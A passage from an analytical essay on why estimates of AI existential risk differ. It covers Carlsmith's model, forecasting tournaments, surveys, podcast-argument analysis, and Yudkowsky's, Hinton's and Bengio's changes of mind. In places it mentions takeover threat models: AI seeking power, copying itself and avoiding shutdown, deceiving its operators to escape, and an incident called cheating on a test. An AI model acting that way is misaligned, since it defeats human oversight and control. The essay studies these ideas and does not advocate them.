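This assumes that people never get better at handling the danger. If the chance started at 1% and halved each period, the total would stay below 2%, however many periods there were. So people who agree that every new generation of AI brings some danger can still disagree enormously about the long-run risk.

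They also point out that if accidents lead to bans, a safety device that saves a small city from an accident might also prevent a ban that would have saved humanity. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh objects that a regulator who allowed accidents in order to bring about a ban would be using the victims as a mere means to help others.

She adds that some catastrophes may not begin with a clear failure. Banks can become steadily more fragile before a financial crisis while still absorbing every small shock. AI could weaken political, economic and military systems in the same way, without any early accident to alert people. Learning from failures would then be too slow, even if no AI tried to seize power.

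### How Carlsmith reached 5%

Carlsmith wrote his report at Open Philanthropy, a large grant-making organisation. He considered AI that beats the best humans at tasks that bring power, makes plans, and understands how power would help it. He broke one kind of existential catastrophe by 2070 into six conditions and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones were true.

| Condition | Probability | Product so far |
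|---|---|---|
| Building such AI becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of these systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
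| The loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith's result of about 5% is quite sensitive to the probabilities he chose. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five would raise it to 12%. He got results from about 1% to 40% when he tried low and high values, and he admitted that his best guess moved between 1% and 10% with his mood. In May 2022 he raised the estimate to over 10%.

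The method is more useful for finding out where people disagree. Someone who shares all his other estimates but gives an 80% chance that safe AI is much harder to build ends up with an overall estimate of about 10%. Someone who puts that chance at 4% ends up with about 0.5%. These two people could then focus on the difficulty of safe design and stop arguing about when powerful AI will arrive.

### Which outcome to break into steps

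Suppose an outcome requires six independent conditions, each with a 90% chance of being met. The chance that all six are met is

0.9^6 ≈ 0.53, or 53%

p(doom) is 53% if disaster requires all six of these conditions, but 47% if survival does. The choice matters far more when the conditions are less certain. At 50% each, the chance of meeting all six is 1.6%, so p(doom) is 1.6% if disaster requires all of them and 98.4% if survival does.

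A sceptic can list everything an AI would have to do to take over, and a pessimist can list everything people would have to get right. We should use the facts to decide between these lists. Every company would have to be careful if a single careless one could kill everyone, whereas a dangerous AI would have to get past several defences if any one of them could stop it.

People can also make mistakes because they prefer moderate probabilities. Yudkowsky calls one such mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. If six steps each have a true chance of 95%, the chance that all six happen is 74%, but a cautious person who gives each step 80% will estimate 26%. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes the opposite error. If ten mutually exclusive routes to disaster each have a true chance of 1%, someone who gives each route 3% will put the total at 30% instead of 10%.

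Carlsmith tried to guard against such errors by restating his argument with three conditions, and again in terms of how things could go well. He got about the same answer each time. But he already knew his first answer and tried to keep his estimates consistent, so this was a weak test.

Cappelen and colleagues start with four ways humanity could survive: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming powerful enough to destroy humanity, humanity bans it, its goals do not lead it to destroy people, or people reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. Only one of these has to work. If each has a 50% chance of working after the previous ones have failed, p(doom) is 0.5^4, or 6.25%. It rises to 66% if each chance is 10% and falls to 0.01% if each is 90%.

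"AI Survival Stories" argues that each route to survival faces serious obstacles, so p(doom) should be at least 5%. To stay below 5%, someone who is 80% sure that AI will never become powerful enough to threaten humanity must also be more than 75% sure that people would survive if it did. Many optimists may well be that confident. The 5% figure also covers thousands of years and includes near-extinction and the loss of human autonomy, so it is not comparable with Carlsmith's estimate of 5% by 2070.

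The philosopher Leonard Dung suggests combining the two approaches. A list of ways to survive probably leaves some out, such as many AIs with bad goals holding each other in check without people disabling any of them, so it would give an upper limit on p(doom). A list of ways to reach disaster is probably incomplete too, so it would give a lower limit. But this works only if the probabilities on each list are about right. If Carlsmith overestimated the probabilities of several of his conditions, his estimate could be too high to serve as a lower limit.

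### When the steps depend on each other

Multiplying the probabilities of successive steps gives the right answer only if each probability assumes that the earlier steps came true. Carlsmith warns that people find it hard to imagine having really learned this.

An example based on the four routes to survival shows how large the mistake can be. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI is hard to control, in which case each route fails with a probability of 90%. Otherwise, each fails with a probability of 10%. Taken alone, every route has a 50% chance of failing, so someone who treated them as independent would put p(doom) at 6.25%. The correct figure is

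0.5 × 0.9^4 + 0.5 × 0.1^4 ≈ 0.33, or 33%

The first failure is evidence that AI is hard to control, so it raises the chance of a second failure from 50% to 82%. Grossi (2025) likewise argues in *What are the odds?* that for someone with no idea how reliable the four safeguards are, the relations between them make p(doom) higher than it first seems.

Dependence between the steps can also favour optimists. If survival requires six conditions with a 90% chance each, and they are always met or missed together, the chance of survival is 90%, compared with 53% if they were independent. When steps tend to happen together, the outcome that requires all of them becomes more likely, whether that is disaster or survival.

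Even if the arithmetic is right, a sceptic can distrust any long argument about the future. People have a poor record of predicting catastrophe, and adding detail can make a story seem more likely when it actually makes it less likely. Carlsmith shares some of this doubt. His scenario felt to him like "a very specific way things could go", and he thinks such visions usually turn out wrong in ways that nobody discussing them considered. He also worried that most of the people he talked to already feared AI.

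But a short argument can depend on as many assumptions as a long one without stating them. The claim that people will keep AI under control, for example, covers every company, every model and every year. Researchers have found that optimists and pessimists differ in how much weight they give to long arguments, so part of their disagreement may be about how to reason.

Grossi distinguishes risk, where people know the odds, from uncertainty, where they do not. Rolling a die is a risk, while superintelligence is much closer to an uncertainty. This distinction counts against low estimates of the chance of catastrophe as much as high ones, as does Deutsch's objection to such estimates. Governments still have to decide, without known odds, whether to allow the technology.

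### Who has to prove what

The burden of proof determines which side loses when the evidence is inconclusive. Criminal courts acquit a defendant whose guilt is doubtful, because they consider it worse to punish an innocent person than to free a guilty one. Drug regulators keep a new medicine off the market until its maker has shown that it is safe enough. Much of the argument about AI is over whether critics should have to show that it is dangerous or developers should have to show that it is safe enough.

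Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a hostile review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, calls their thesis an extraordinary claim that requires extraordinary evidence. Cappelen and colleagues want sceptics to explain how humanity will survive. Dung thinks neither side may assume its own view is true until it is disproved. That is surely right as a rule about belief, since a lack of proof of danger does not prove safety. But it gives little help with decisions, because a company has to decide whether to train its next model without proof either way.

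In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), the philosopher Hans Jonas argued that when people are uncertain about the effects of a powerful technology, they should give more weight to the prediction of disaster than to the prediction of success. He reasoned that evolution works in small steps and can survive its mistakes, whereas modern technology takes large steps whose effects may be irreversible. He thought nobody has the right to gamble with humanity's existence, however attractive the prize.

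Jonas meant fear as a guide to action, not as evidence, so following his rule should not change a person's p(doom). His rule is most persuasive when a technology offers only extra comfort. He allowed people to take great risks to prevent a great evil but not to gain a great good, and supporters of AI can say they want to prevent deaths from disease. If every imaginable disaster counted, his rule would forbid almost everything new.

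The precautionary principle is a family of rules used in environmental law. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Most optimists could accept such a mild rule for AI. The 1998 Wingspread Statement, by a group of scientists, lawyers and activists, is much stricter and puts the burden of proof on those who want to go ahead with an activity.

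Vredenburgh shows that a precautionary rule can give opposite answers depending on how many decisions it covers. Suppose a government forbids anything with at least a 1% chance of killing everyone, and each new AI model adds a chance of 0.1%. Judged separately, each model is below the limit and might bring large benefits, so the government should allow it. But twenty models together carry a risk of about 2%, which is over the limit. She doubts that politicians, who have been short-sighted about climate change, would consider the whole series.

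The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made a more basic objection in *Laws of Fear* (2005). Every option carries some risk, so a strict precautionary principle forbids both action and inaction. It seems to give guidance only because people notice some dangers and overlook others. Carlsmith, for example, thinks the reaction to nuclear power accidents in countries such as the United States plausibly did more harm than good. Building AI might cause extinction, but refusing to build it would let people die of diseases it could have cured.

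Sunstein defended a narrower principle for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, under which people should lean towards the option with the least bad worst outcome, as long as they don't give up too much by doing so. This doesn't necessarily rule out superintelligence, as a pessimist might think, because the worst outcome without it could also be extinction, perhaps from an engineered pandemic that AI would have stopped. Replying that the pandemic is less likely requires estimating probabilities, which the principle assumes nobody can do.

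Max More, a philosopher who helped found extropianism, proposed the opposite default in 2004. His proactionary principle treats the freedom to innovate as highly valuable and puts the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. They have to count the benefits people would lose as well as the harm the restrictions would prevent. The principle suits technologies such as aircraft, where society can survive early mistakes.

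More also asks that restrictions be proportionate to the probability and size of the harm. His principle could therefore support strict limits on an AI if good evidence showed a 20% chance that it would kill everyone. He and Jonas would disagree most about an AI whose danger nobody could estimate, because Jonas would forbid the gamble and More would ask those who opposed the AI for evidence.

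## What studies of the disagreement have found

The arguments people give may not be the ones their estimates depend on. An engineer might cite the good record of technology but actually be optimistic because slowing AI seems wrong to them, perhaps without realising it. Researchers have tried to learn what the estimates depend on by having the two sides argue for weeks, surveying AI experts and analysing hundreds of recorded interviews.

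### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which experts and superforecasters estimated the main risks to humanity and had an incentive to share persuasive arguments. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) reports that the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, about eight times the median superforecaster's 0.38%. Neither group persuaded the other much.

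Experts gave higher probabilities than superforecasters for every possible cause of extinction, including nuclear weapons and biological threats. Some of their disagreement about AI may therefore come from a general difference in how the two groups think about catastrophes. But the gap was much wider for AI than for the other dangers, so a general difference can't explain all of it.

Alexander suspected that many participants had hardly encountered the arguments about extinction by AI, and that they couldn't absorb them in a couple of months while also discussing a dozen other questions. Other readers suspected that the experts had spent too long talking to people who agreed with them. The institute designed its next study partly to test these explanations.

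### Eight weeks of argument

That study ran in April and May 2023 as an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree try to state each other's views fairly and agree on what evidence would change their minds. The institute recruited 22 people. The eleven sceptics, nine superforecasters and two experts, came from the tournament, where each had put the chance of extinction by AI below 1%.

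The eleven "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew about AI. The institute expected each of them to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. It looked for them first through recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which also paid for the study, and then searched more widely.

The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project and the concerned participants 31. They argued on an online forum and in video calls, where each person had to summarise an opponent's view. The journal *Risk Analysis* published an account of the study in December 2025 as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025). These are the median forecasts from the institute's full report:

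| Forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, after eight weeks | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills over 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| Powerful AI by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| At least one of several severe harms from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

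The debate accounted for little of the small convergence that did occur. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six said they had done so because governments and the public were taking AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates and four lowered them. By the end, all the sceptics' estimates were 2% or lower, while those of the concerned participants were 2.4% or higher.

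The study defined existential catastrophe more narrowly than usual, as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with either fewer than a million people alive or a world economy below $1 trillion a year. An AI takeover that left billions of people comfortable but powerless would not count. The definition explains only part of the gap between the groups, because they also disagreed widely on whether AI would kill most of humanity.

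Misunderstanding does not seem to explain much of the disagreement either. Rosenberg and colleagues found that participants could summarise their opponents' arguments well. The researchers regard this as moderate evidence that the disagreement is real. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary on the Effective Altruism Forum noticed an exception. The concerned group began its account of its own position by saying that many things must go right for humanity to survive, but the sceptics left this out when they described that position. As in the six-step example, a p(doom) can depend heavily on whether many things must go right for survival or go wrong for disaster.

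### Why evidence by 2030 might settle little

Participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change someone's view of the main issue. They and the organisers proposed about 250, most about events before 2030. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between the median pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

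This sounds disappointing, but simple arithmetic explains why strong cruxes are hard to find. Suppose a pessimist has a p(doom) of 25% and an optimist has one of 1%. Both think there is a 50% chance that METR will find such an AI by 2030. If it does, the pessimist will move to 30% and the optimist to 2%. If it doesn't, they will move to 20% and 0%. The gap will be either 28 points or 20, so on average it will be

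0.5 × 28 + 0.5 × 20 = 24 points

which is the gap they have now. Two consistent people who agree on how likely each answer is cannot expect the answer to bring them closer on average.

The pessimist and the optimist can expect their estimates to converge if they disagree about what METR will find. Suppose their present estimates are still 25% and 1%. The pessimist thinks a positive finding is 80% likely and would move to 28% after one and 13% without one. The optimist thinks it is 20% likely and would move to 4% after one and 0.25% without one. A positive finding would leave the gap at 24 points, but without one it would narrow to 12.75 points, so on average they would end up closer.

 

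A good crux therefore has to be a question on which the two sides make different predictions, but in the 2022 tournament experts and superforecasters often agreed about the near future.

The two groups also wanted different evidence. The concerned participants' best cruxes were mostly about alignment research, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI seeking power in harmful ways, because theoretical arguments rarely persuaded them but a real demonstration would. The attack on Hugging Face arguably comes close to such a demonstration, though a sceptic could reasonably call it cheating on a test.

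### The same danger at different dates

Both groups thought that AI would probably surpass people in over 95% of economically important kinds of mental work by 2100. They disagreed about what would follow and how soon. The sceptics expected that physical abilities would also matter and that many less common tasks would still need people. They also thought that killing everyone would remain difficult and that society would respond better to the danger.

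The gap nearly closes for severe harms over a thousand years, which included extinction, a halving of the population, and a fall in average well-being to below 4 out of 10. If the yearly risk is constant, a 30% risk over a thousand years is equivalent to about 2.7% by 2100. The sceptics' figure of 0.12% for existential catastrophe is much lower, partly because it covers only the worst outcomes.

How much this difference in timing matters depends on a person's moral views. On the impersonal view, a catastrophe in 2600 would be nearly as bad as one in 2060, so the sceptics' 30% should be almost as worrying as the other group's 40%. Someone who cares only about people alive today can ignore most of the sceptics' 30%. Even on the impersonal view, a distant danger is less urgent, because later generations will have time to work on it.

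The sceptics did not seem to care less about humanity. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." Another thought that governments should respond to a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity in the same way as to a 25% chance. These remarks are evidence against the view that different values were the main cause of the disagreement, at least in this group. But the four explanations that Rosenberg and colleagues examined did not include a difference in moral values, so the study is weaker evidence about values than about forecasts.

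### Habits of reasoning and temperament

The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants started from the fact that many large mammals died out after humans arrived. The concerned participants also gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments, which the sceptics thought were of little use for prediction.

The concerned participants' trust in long arguments may reflect less of a difference in worldview than it seems. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary asked whether they trust such arguments on other subjects too. If they do so only for AI, they may be making an exception for an idea they are attached to. Another reader thought pessimists have to argue this way because they must explain why the future will be different, while sceptics need only point out that nothing similar has ever happened.

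A third reader accepted that explanation but did not think it helped the pessimists' case, since long arguments about the future are usually wrong even when there is a good reason to make them. He thought it significant that the arguments had not persuaded people with strong forecasting records. He also suspected AI safety researchers of bias, because they may be among the most important people in history if they are right, while superforecasters would lose little by raising their estimates from 0.1% to 2%.

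The institute found some hints of personality differences, though nobody gave the participants a personality test. The sceptics spent longer on each question, met more of their deadlines and answered emails more readily, so they may have been more conscientious. A simpler explanation is that most of them were superforecasters, and people probably need patience and attention to detail to earn that title. Some early reviewers guessed that the concerned group was more open to new experiences.

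The institute recruited mostly superforecasters for one group and found much of the other through Open Philanthropy and the effective altruism movement. Any difference between the groups could come from their training, friends or jobs as easily as from their views on AI. The institute also chose people because they disagreed strongly, so the study cannot show how common either view is.

Friends and colleagues seem to influence people's views on AI risk. For both groups, one of the most informative cruxes was whether their own peers would change their minds by 2030. This could be conformity, but Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that participants would take a change of mind among people they trust as a sign of important new evidence.

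### Tools and agents

Field looked for the sources of disagreement in a wider group by surveying 111 people who had published on machine learning, taken graduate courses in it or worked in it. About two-thirds were academics. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements about AI, and their answers tended to fall into two clusters.

People in the first cluster saw AI as a controllable tool. They tended to agree that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. People in the second cluster saw AI as an agent that might escape control, and expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation. The two groups disagree about what AI will be like, and their disagreement closely resembles the one between LeCun and Pinker on one side and Omohundro and Bostrom on the other.

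The respondents agreed more about what to do. Most (77%) thought that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and only 17% thought that safety work often slows progress and wastes time. People in industry agreed with the second statement slightly less than the safety researchers did. Many of these experts could still accept Andreessen's duty of progress, since a person can value safety research and oppose a pause.

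People who wanted human-level AI soon were more confident that we can always turn AI off than people who never wanted anyone to build it. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), the first group averaged 3.4 and the second 1.8. The sensible explanation is that trust in the off switch makes speed look safe. But people who already want speed may come to trust the off switch, as the research on moral coherence would predict. A single survey cannot distinguish between these explanations.

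### Whether sceptics just haven't read the literature

Field suggests that scepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it. Many respondents did not know basic AI safety terms. For example, only 21% knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well, about 16% knew a little about it, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. Field's abstract wrongly gives 21% as the share who had heard of the term.

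Respondents who knew AI safety terms tended to be more worried. Of those who were at least fairly familiar with "scalable oversight", meaning ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% thought that people can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the others. Familiarity was less closely linked to overall concern. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that people overstate catastrophic risks, so it accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that belief.

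Much of this could come from the safety researchers, who made up about 9% of respondents. Most of them had taken part in the same Cambridge fellowship as Field. They know the terms because of their work, and probably chose that work because they were worried.

An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose that 40 of 100 other experts trust the off switch, and that knowing about scalable oversight makes no difference to them. Fifteen of the 100 know the term, and 6 of those 15 trust the switch. Now add ten safety researchers who all know the term and all distrust the switch. Among people who know the term, the share who trust the switch is

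6 / 25 = 24%

Among those who don't, the share is still 34 out of 85, or 40%. Most of a gap like the one in the survey would appear even if learning about scalable oversight changed nobody's mind.

The survey also found that the most worried respondents were slightly less familiar with the engineering side of machine learning. Sceptics could argue that if unfamiliarity with safety research explains optimism, unfamiliarity with real systems might explain pessimism. Both correlations are open to the same doubts, and the sample may not be representative, since only about 10% of the 1,090 people Field emailed replied.

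Field also had respondents read a short passage, which was either a warning about AI by Stuart Russell or the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, an older essay about dangerous technologies, or a news article that did not mention extinction. Concern rose slightly, but the passages had no clear effect. This is some evidence against the idea that hearing the arguments is enough to persuade sceptics, though five minutes of reading is a weak test.

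### What a single evening can change

The Harvard event on AI risk in March 2026 had a larger effect. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, then spent 35 minutes answering questions and counterarguments from Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, before taking questions from the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares the answers that 89 people gave before and after the event. In the adapted AI Impacts question, they were asked to assume that companies would develop AI largely unimpeded.

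The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people did not change their answer, but of the 35 who did, 29 raised it. Estimates changed most among newcomers. Nine of the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates, and none lowered them. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered their estimates, and the other eight did not change theirs.

People also became more confident, especially the newcomers. An hour's discussion can reasonably make someone surer of a view, but the newcomers had heard the case mainly from one of its best-known advocates. They might have moved the other way if they had heard LeCun instead. The study had no comparison group, and Soares was both the speaker and a co-author. People answered the second survey straight after the event, so nobody knows how many kept their new estimates.

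Before the event, people who knew more about the subject gave much the same estimates as those who knew less. Afterwards, those who knew less tended to give higher estimates. This is evidence against the idea that familiarity with the subject makes people more concerned. The audience was self-selected, which may be why even the newcomers were so worried beforehand.

Together with the adversarial collaboration, this suggests that arguments move people mainly when they first hear them. The collaboration's 22 participants had already formed their views, and weeks of discussion hardly changed them. If so, the side a technologist hears first could have a lasting influence on their p(doom). Testing this would require following newcomers for years.

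### Where arguments on a podcast part ways

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to analyse interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast instead of recruiting participants for a study. The episodes date from April 2018 to March 2026, and guests on the podcast often talk for two or three hours.

The models first summarised each guest's views on AI and broke them into conclusions and supporting premises. They sorted the premises into five types: present or past facts, forecasts, claims about cause and effect, definitions, and evaluations (claims about what is good or bad). When an argument needed a premise the guest had not stated, the models supplied it.

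For existential risk, this produced 87 optimistic conclusions and 106 pessimistic ones. The models compared almost every pairing of an optimistic argument with a pessimistic one, even if the two guests had never met, and found that 82% of the pairs reached incompatible conclusions. They then looked for the points where the arguments in a pair conflicted. A point of conflict was a "root" if it did not depend on any other disagreement between the two arguments.

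LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, disagreed on seven points, three of them fundamental. These were whether superintelligence will arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, whether good AIs could defeat rogue ones, and whether people's past success in finding countermeasures applies to a danger that allows no second chance. The other four, including whether better AI is automatically safer, depended on the first. Both men treated extinction as unacceptable.

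Koçak and colleagues judged whether a type of disagreement was common by comparing its frequency with how often that type of premise appeared. If 40% of the premises in two arguments are factual, about 40% of the disagreements should be factual too, unless people disagree about facts more often or less often than about other things.

| Type of premise | Share of root disagreements | Share expected from the premises |
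|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecast | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Present or past fact | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Evaluation | 11.1% | 16.6% |
| Definition | 4.0% | 5.5% |

Two-thirds of the root disagreements were about forecasts or claims about cause and effect. Guests often talked about facts but seldom disagreed about them. Fewer root disagreements than expected were about evaluations, but among all disagreements, evaluations appeared about as often as expected (16.05% against 16.55%).

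The method can detect disagreements about values when people express them. In arguments about AI companions and human relationships, evaluations made up about 30% of the roots. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman, for example, did not dispute evidence that people felt less lonely after talking to a chatbot, but still preferred human company.

However, people have little reason to mention values when they debate extinction. Whether AI will kill everyone is a question about what will happen, so people defend their answers with forecasts and causal claims. Someone who came to believe that AI is safe because they think progress is a duty would still argue the same way, and the models would classify their argument accordingly. Koçak and colleagues acknowledge that the reasons people express may differ from the private reasoning behind their opinions. The study's results are good evidence of what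 the two sides argue about, but much weaker evidence of why they hold their views.

The five types also do not include a separate one for disputes about what counts as evidence. Andreessen told Fridman that warnings of extinction are untestable, and that they rest on the idea of an AI clever enough to destroy the world but stupid enough to follow rules blindly. Yudkowsky described a specific way in which an AI might deceive its operators and escape. The models classified one root disagreement as factual and the other as causal, but the two men were partly arguing about which kinds of argument should be believed. The sceptics and the concerned participants in the adversarial collaboration had a similar dispute.

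Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted arguments against summaries written by language models and accepted 196 without reservation. They did not check how the models later classified the disagreements. The guests are also an unusual sample, because one host chose them for being interesting to listen to.

Across all topics related to AI, guests from industry were less likely than academics to reach pessimistic conclusions. We would expect this if self-interest makes people in industry more optimistic, or if optimists are more likely to take jobs there. Pessimistic conclusions also rested on more premises than optimistic ones, 5.85 against 5.47 on average, which fits the finding that pessimists rely more on long arguments, though the difference is small.

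### How well each group predicted AI progress

If the disagreement is largely about forecasts, we can check which side has forecast AI better. In the 2022 tournament, experts expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and superforecasters expected it in 2035. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* cites work from 2025 in which AI systems had reached gold-medal level. Both forecasts were too late, the experts' by about five years and the superforecasters' by about ten.

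According to You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a September 2025 follow-up found that both groups had badly underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had reportedly given a probability of only 9.7% to benchmark results that then occurred. This account is second-hand, so the exact figure needs confirmation, but the Olympiad forecasts erred in the same direction.

These errors weaken one reason for trusting the superforecasters' low estimates of extinction. Their assumption that the world usually changes slowly led them to forecast AI's abilities poorly. They had also built their reputation on questions with much shorter time horizons. In one comparison of superforecasters with other forecasters, questions stayed open for an average of 214 days.

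But a person can underestimate AI's abilities and still be right about the danger. The sceptics already gave powerful AI a 90% chance of arriving by 2100, and progress in many AI abilities was not a strong crux for either group. An earlier-than-expected gold medal in mathematics is weak evidence about whether AI will try to harm people or whether people will be able to stop it. The early win matters more to someone whose optimism depends on having decades to prepare.

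Most of the questions from the adversarial collaboration will have answers in 2030. It should then be clearer which group better understood the next few years of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute leaves open how much this should increase trust in that group's forecasts for 2100, since nobody yet knows how quickly forecasts lose accuracy over so many decades.

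## Changes of mind, and whether a belief's origin counts against it

Most participants in the adversarial collaboration ended with roughly the views they started with. People who have changed sides offer a different kind of evidence, because we can see which of their other beliefs changed along with their estimate of the danger. Their accounts need some caution, since people usually write them afterwards and may remember the reasons that make the change look sensible.

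### Yudkowsky's reversal

Yudkowsky's *Sites* (1996), a message announcing web pages he had written at 17, gives the "Interim Meaning Of Life" as "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" By the Singularity he meant the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence. In 2008 he published a series of blog posts about how he came to believe in this goal and why he stopped.

Yudkowsky's enthusiasm grew out of a belief in progress much like Andreessen's. In *Raised in Technophilia* (Yudkowsky, 2008), he describes growing up with a clear idea that the scientists and engineers who had raised living standards were the good side and the people who had opposed vaccines and steam engines were the bad side. When someone said that technology had risks as well as benefits, he assumed they either wanted applause or wanted the technology banned.

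He also expected a superintelligence to be good. He had worked out his own ethics by thinking hard, so he concluded that a much better thinker would have much better ethics, as he recalls in *My Childhood Death Spiral* (Yudkowsky, 2008). By 1997 he had an argument that seemed to make the conclusion inescapable, which he reconstructs in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* (Yudkowsky, 2008):

1. Either life has a meaning or it has none.
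2. If it has none, every outcome is worth the same and no choice matters, so people can ignore this possibility when they decide what to do.
3. If it has one, humans have failed to find it, but a superintelligence could.
4. So people should build a superintelligence.

If someone objected that the machine might kill everyone, he would answer that either killing everyone was the right thing to do, or nothing was right or wrong and there was no reason to hold back. This assumes that any mind that worked out what was right would do it. Bostrom's sand-counting AI is a counterexample, since it could understand human morality perfectly and go on counting sand.

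Yudkowsky's first doubts came in 1997 or 1998, during a debate about molecular nanotechnology, meaning machines that could build things atom by atom. Other enthusiasts said people could easily defend themselves against its misuse. He thought this was foolish, and realised for the first time that a technology might wipe out intelligent life. He still planned to build AI, but now because he had decided that it had to arrive before the dangerous nanotechnology.

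The plan collapsed in 2002, when Yudkowsky was writing a science-fiction story about a physical effect that forces a chosen outcome to happen. In *My Naturalistic Awakening* (Yudkowsky, 2008), he explains that he compared this effect with human intelligence and natural selection and saw that all three narrow the future to a small range of possibilities. He called anything that does this an optimisation process. A powerful one could steer the world towards any outcome, including a worthless one. When he applied this idea to the AI he had designed in 1997, he concluded that the AI would have killed everyone and turned whatever it could reach into generic tools, such as computers with no programs to run.

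This is essentially the orthogonality thesis, and it is a real argument, whatever one thinks of the story it came from. It also has weak points. One reader of the post objected that human minds don't work like this, and that he had seen no evidence that self-improving minds tend to become optimisers of this kind.

Yudkowsky says that his feelings changed as well. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (Yudkowsky, 2008), he writes that he had always worn a seat belt because he knew he could die, but had treated the future of humanity as indestructible. Concern for his status also held him back, because people who wanted to build human-level AI respected those who were ready to write code, and he would have had to tell them he wasn't.

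Yudkowsky mostly kept his belief in the value of progress. When he writes that his "childhood technophilia finally broke", he means that he stopped trusting that the future would turn out well. In 2008 he still thought that regulators did more harm than good by being slow. He cited an estimate that delays in approving medicines in the United States caused at least 20,000 deaths a year, while the longer checks prevented about 5,000. His website also lists an essay defending transhumanism, in which he asks why people should stop preferring life to death at a certain age.

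The belief Yudkowsky changed was about what a superintelligence would want. His moral beliefs seem to have affected how long the change took, since about four years passed between his first doubts and the collapse of the plan. These dates are approximate, because Yudkowsky says he is unsure of the order of events, and a commenter who remembered the period thought most of them had happened about a year earlier.

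### Hinton and Bengio in 2023

Hinton told the *New York Times* in May 2023 that he used to think AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more. He changed his mind partly because of an argument about hardware, which Bengio recounts in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. Digital computers calculate exactly, so many copies of one AI can learn from different data and then share what they have learned with each other by copying numbers. People have to explain what they have learned, and speech carries only about 39 bits of information a second.

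An AI with a trillion adjustable numbers of 16 bits each contains 16 trillion bits. Someone reading them aloud at 39 bits a second would need about 13,000 years, while computers in a data centre could copy them in minutes. Much of this information would be useless to a person, so the comparison exaggerates AI's advantage in sharing knowledge, but it explains why Hinton came to think that digital minds might learn better than brains.

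Hinton's argument is about how capable AI could become, and a fast learner could still be harmless. To conclude that AI is dangerous, he also needs a claim about control, and he has often pointed out that less intelligent beings rarely control more intelligent ones. He told the newspaper that part of him regretted his life's work, but he still expected AI to do a great deal of good, especially in medicine.

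Bengio recalls that in 2019 he read a draft of *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell's book about losing control of AI. He understood its argument but carried on with his research, because he thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away and the systems in his laboratory were too incompetent to seem threatening. When ChatGPT came out, he first looked for its mistakes. Within a month or two its command of language had impressed him, and GPT-4 also seemed to reason better. He changed his forecast for human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence.

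He then signed the Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter calling for a pause. As he read more about safety, he concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable.

Field's survey raised the possibility that sceptics haven't read the safety literature. But Bengio had read one of its best-known books and remained fairly relaxed for more than three years. He changed his mind because of evidence about timing, which made an argument he already knew seem urgent. Someone who already expected human-level AI within 20 years would have had much less reason to change their mind when ChatGPT appeared.

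Bengio still wants people to enjoy the benefits of AI, but his view of progress changed in one respect. Before 2023 he had never asked himself whether some knowledge could be dangerous, or whether some code should not be available to everyone. He says he began asking these questions after he started to see AI as dangerous, so the change looks more like a result of his new estimate of the risk than a cause of it.

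### What made the danger hard to accept

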